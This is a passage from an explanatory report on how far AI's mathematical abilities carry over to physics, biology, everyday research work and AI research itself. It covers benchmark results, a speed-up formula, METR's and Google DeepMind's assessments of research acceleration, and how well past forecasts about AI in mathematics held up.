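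GPT-6 Astra does much worse on questions that nobody has answered. Li and colleagues gave the model up to 12 hours, without web access, on each of their 82 unresolved problems in mathematics and physics. Four other AI models graded the answers and, on average, marked 14% of the problems as solved. The two strictest graders accepted nine solutions each, and the most lenient accepted 15. One solution that all four accepted concerns Linus Pauling's estimate of residual entropy, the disorder that remains in a substance such as ice near absolute zero. Neither this test nor *TheoPhysEval* involved experiments, so the drop from 98% to 14% has more to do with how routine the questions are than with any need for experiments.

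According to Chandra and colleagues, AI agents working alone have solved important open problems in mathematics but have not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. OpenAI's October result on the existence of certain quantum field theories may be an exception, though it answers a mathematical question about physics. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist reaches a concrete calculation only late in a project, after constructing a theory and choosing a question about it. If the calculation proves too hard, a good researcher finds an easier one that is just as interesting. In the group's experience, current agents do this poorly, and when asked for new problems they dwell on details that people find uninteresting. The group has no measurements of this, and other physicists may have had different experiences.

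Final answers are also an incomplete test of work in physics. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark in which models reproduce and extend published theory, notes that a correct numerical answer doesn't establish that the analytical argument behind it is valid. The models' remaining failures on the benchmark include missing arguments, mistakes about theoretical structure, and algebra errors.

### Protein design and everyday research

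The evidence from laboratories is thinner. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Biologists usually use specialized models for this task. UA.News, summarizing a report in Nature, said about 11% of the designs bound their targets.

An 11% success rate would be poor for a system whose proofs nobody could check, but it can be very useful in a laboratory that tests many designs at once. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, testing 20 would give about a 90% chance that at least one binds. The rate for a difficult target could be much lower than the average, though, and binding is only an early requirement for a drug.

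This is some evidence for transfer, since the models are not biology models, but it is not clean evidence because specialized models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. It also shows that the lack of fast checking still matters, since a proof assistant can check a proof in minutes, while someone has to make and test each protein.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, which needs few experiments but often has no exact question. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI grades the results by the standards it applies to its employees. In October, the two leading models each scored 65%.

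A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. Chandra and colleagues found the same weaknesses in physics, although in both studies the judges were people assessing models on work from their own jobs.

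The gap between the two leaders is also informative, because they roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. An earlier comparison found a smaller difference. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on the mathematics version of the index and 164 on the software version, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Strength in mathematics therefore goes with strength elsewhere, but not closely enough to predict which model will do better work.

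On this evidence, AI's ability to calculate and prove things transfers well to other theoretical fields. There is much less evidence that AI can choose questions or judge findings, and it hasn't clearly shown these abilities even in mathematics. AI may still improve quickly at this work. Claude's leading score rose 17 points between the two Epoch AI rounds, assuming the grading was comparable.

### Problems that need only reasoning and computation

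Some scientific problems may share all the advantages of mathematics. To try to find them, MICDE, a computational science institute at the University of Michigan, developed *The Scientific Challenge Atlas* with OpenAI and two US national laboratories. The atlas lists important open questions that scientists could answer without new experiments or observations. Each entry must include the question, a description of what an answer would look like and a way to verify it.

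MICDE sorts scientific problems into three regimes. In Regime A, existing data and theory already imply the answer, but nobody has combined them to find it, as when researchers have overlooked a mechanism in old data. In Regime B, scientists have a computer model they trust and need to search a huge number of possibilities with it, such as candidate designs for a material. In Regime C, scientists need new measurements because the existing data can't determine the answer or the models aren't trustworthy enough. The atlas excludes problems in Regime C.

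The project's hypothesis is that Regimes A and B contain "a meaningful fraction" of important unsolved problems. MICDE doesn't give a number, and its registry is too small to estimate one from. In August 2026, MICDE's *The Atlas* listed four problems, all under theoretical physics. It had none yet in biology or computational science, and materials problems were "coming soon". Two of the four listed problems are essentially pure mathematics. One of these is whether there is an upper limit on certain numbers that describe the shape of Calabi–Yau threefolds, which are spaces that string theorists use.

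Another is a nine-loop calculation in a simplified theory of particle physics, where more loops make a calculation more precise but much harder. AI may already have done it. Chandra and colleagues cite a September post by Anthropic, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, as an example of agents solving well-defined problems, and the post may concern the same calculation.

The empty biology section is weak evidence, because the project is new and its organizers started with physics. Still, the share of questions in Regimes A and B is probably large in theoretical physics and small in medicine, where the usual question is what a treatment does to patients. To measure this share, researchers could take lists of important questions that each field has already published and ask specialists to sort a random sample of the questions into the three regimes. Using lists made for other purposes would avoid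 counting only problems that suit AI.

### What happens when only part of the work speeds up

AI can also help with problems in Regime C, because a project that needs new measurements usually involves reading, planning and analysis too. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

speed-up = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks and AI does 30 weeks of the work 100 times faster. Those 30 weeks shrink to 0.3 and the other 70 stay the same, so the project takes 70.3 weeks, a speed-up of about 1.4 times. If AI could do 90 weeks of the work 100 times faster, the project would take 10.9 weeks, a speed-up of about 9 times.

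| Share of work accelerated (*p*) | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | No limit on *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the top row, better AI makes almost no difference unless it can take on more of the work. Mathematics provides good evidence that *k* can be large. For $11, a model solved one First Proof problem that had taken people four to five months. But mathematics provides little evidence about *p* in other fields, and *p* matters more for most experimental science.

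The formula leaves out several things, some of which would make the speed-up larger. It treats the project as a fixed list of steps, but researchers can change their plans when one kind of work becomes faster. A chemist with 100 times as much analysis might choose better experiments and need fewer of them. Economists often describe this kind of substitution with a Cobb–Douglas model, in which the speed-up is *kᵖ*. With *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 100, that gives 10 instead of 2. The speed-up in most fields is probably between these figures, since better analysis can replace some experiments but not a final clinical trial.

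The choice of model matters even for programming. Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, wrote a LessWrong post about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers. A commenter noted that if people had spent half their time on work other than coding, and each unit of code still required as much of that work, no coding tool could more than double useful code output. Another reader described a company that can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

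The formula also leaves out the work that AI creates. If *p* is 0.9 and *k* is 100, but people must spend 10% of the original project time checking the AI's output, the speed-up falls from 9.2 to 4.8. Checking took a lot of work in Aletheia's search through the Erdős problems, where most of the answers that people graded were wrong. It takes people much less work when Lean can do most of it, which is another reason to expect smaller gains outside mathematics.

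The formula also measures only how quickly people finish projects they would have done anyway. Some work becomes worthwhile only when it takes little effort, such as attempting all 492 conjectures in OEIS Open, which nobody would have spent a career doing. Such work adds to headroom without making any existing project faster.

### AI research as a test case

AI research is somewhere between mathematics and laboratory science. A program can score a new model automatically, but testing a new training method can take a lot of computing. Experts disagreed about how far AI research could be automated well before the results of 2026. *When AI Builds AI*, Newman, Khan and colleagues' report on a July 2025 workshop, describes some observers who saw AI's growing role as a step towards full automation and others who saw it as an ordinary extension of software tools.

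The most detailed evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. METR used an index of scores on well-specified tasks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

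The estimate depends on the method. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge the strongest evidence. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

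Doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require a much larger increase in researchers' productivity, according to Cotra's (2026) *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through more training compute and better methods, so if compute grows as before, methods must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes labor and computing for experiments. In a Cobb–Douglas model where the two matter equally, labor must become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

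If methods improve 2.5 times as fast and AI makes the accelerated work 12 times faster, the fixed-steps formula puts *p*, the share of the work that AI accelerates, at about 0.65. About a third of the work would then be unaffected, which would limit the overall speed-up to about 2.9 however much faster AI made the rest. Forecasts of explosive acceleration therefore depend on AI taking over the remaining third or on researchers finding ways around it. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

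In October, Google DeepMind assessed its own research in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company found no significant speed-up in that research. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing and organizational investment.

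The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since given a different account. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, reports that he told the Financial Times in late November that recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build their successors) was a major factor in the quality and pace of the Gemini 4 models. He did not claim the process runs without people.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The two companies may be at different stages, and the low end of METR's range is close to no acceleration. The index could also stay steady even if AI contributes a lot. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace.

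Mathematics can settle only a little of this disagreement. It makes METR's central estimate more credible, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and mathematics shows how fast AI can improve at those. But Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up even though it had strong mathematical systems, including AlphaProof and Aletheia, so being good at mathematics is evidently not enough to accelerate AI research.

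Mathematics benchmarks are also becoming less useful for detecting acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses four measures, one of which combines scores on school-level, contest and FrontierMath problems. A model that scores 98% on the hardest tier has almost no room to show faster progress. Solve rates on a fixed set of open problems would work better if every new model gets the same budget.

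### How well people forecast AI in mathematics

Past forecasts about mathematics may show how to correct current forecasts about science. Some of the most useful come from interviews that Epoch AI held around the end of 2024 with Tao, Gowers, the Fields medalist Richard Borcherds and the olympiad coach Evan Chen. The forecasting site Metaculus ran a more precise question, *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, in which 118 forecasters estimated how many AI solutions the FrontierMath: Open Problems list would show on 1 May 2026. They gave about 63% to one or fewer, which was the outcome, 29% to two, and 8% to more than two.

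| Forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Tao: AI will help formalize a paper as its author explains it, in about five years | Available in about two years | Too slow |
| Tao: AI is very unlikely to do research unassisted within three to four years | Single prompts produced most of OpenAI's October results, but people chose the problems | Too slow for proofs |
| Borcherds: AI will overtake people at research in about ten years | Undecided | |
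| Chen: language models would be very good at generating conjectures | Under 9% of papers with substantive AI use report using it to formulate problems | Too optimistic so far |
| Metaculus: 37% chance of two or more solutions | One or fewer | Slightly too fast |
| Superforecasters: 10% chance that anyone solves another Millennium problem by the end of 2026 | AI helped solve at least two | Too slow |

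The two probability forecasts can be scored by squaring the probability each gave to the wrong outcome. A perfect forecast scores 0, a coin flip 0.25, and complete confidence in the wrong answer 1. The Metaculus forecasters scored 0.14 and the superforecasters 0.81. One bad score proves little, since events with a 10% chance do happen. The Metaculus result also depended on Epoch AI's decision in March to remove one AI-solved problem from the list. If that problem had stayed, the answer might have been two.

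In most of the larger errors, people underestimated how soon AI would formalize research, prove general statements and solve famous problems. Borcherds had warned about this kind of mistake. Strong chess players once told him that computers would never understand some things about chess and that progress would soon stall, but it never did.

The same has happened with AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up the research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is well above that range.

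This is a small sample, and people remember forecasts that were badly wrong better than those that were roughly right. Litt, for example, predicted almost exactly how many First Proof problems public models would solve. But the errors show a plausible pattern. Forecasters were too cautious about tasks with an exact statement and a reliable check, while the one forecast here about finding good questions was too optimistic. People forecasting AI in other sciences should therefore expect faster progress on calculation, coding and proof than they are inclined to predict, but nothing in this record supports the same correction for choosing questions or running experiments.

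### What this means for long-range forecasts

Long-range forecasts usually concern much broader milestones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), a panel estimated when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

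The panel answered in April and May, before most of the results that mathematicians now consider important. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs and METR's assessment came months later. Panelists who shared the superforecasters' view of the Millennium problems would have good reason to choose earlier dates now.

It is less clear how much earlier the milestone would arrive, because it requires success in every such occupation. Its date therefore depends on the occupation that is hardest for AI, and mathematics is likely to be among the easiest. Suppose a forecaster expected AI to reach this level in mathematics in 2035 and in the hardest occupation in 2050, then learned that it will do so in mathematics by 2028. The 2050 date would move seven years earlier only if the same abilities are holding AI back in both. If the hardest occupation depends on judgment that nobody can score automatically,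 the date may hardly move.

Mathematics could have a larger effect mainly by speeding up AI research. If AI doubles the rate at which companies improve their models, progress could come sooner on every kind of task, including those that have little in common with proofs. The 2050 date therefore depends more on whether METR's estimate holds up and extends to poorly specified work than on how many other famous conjectures AI proves.
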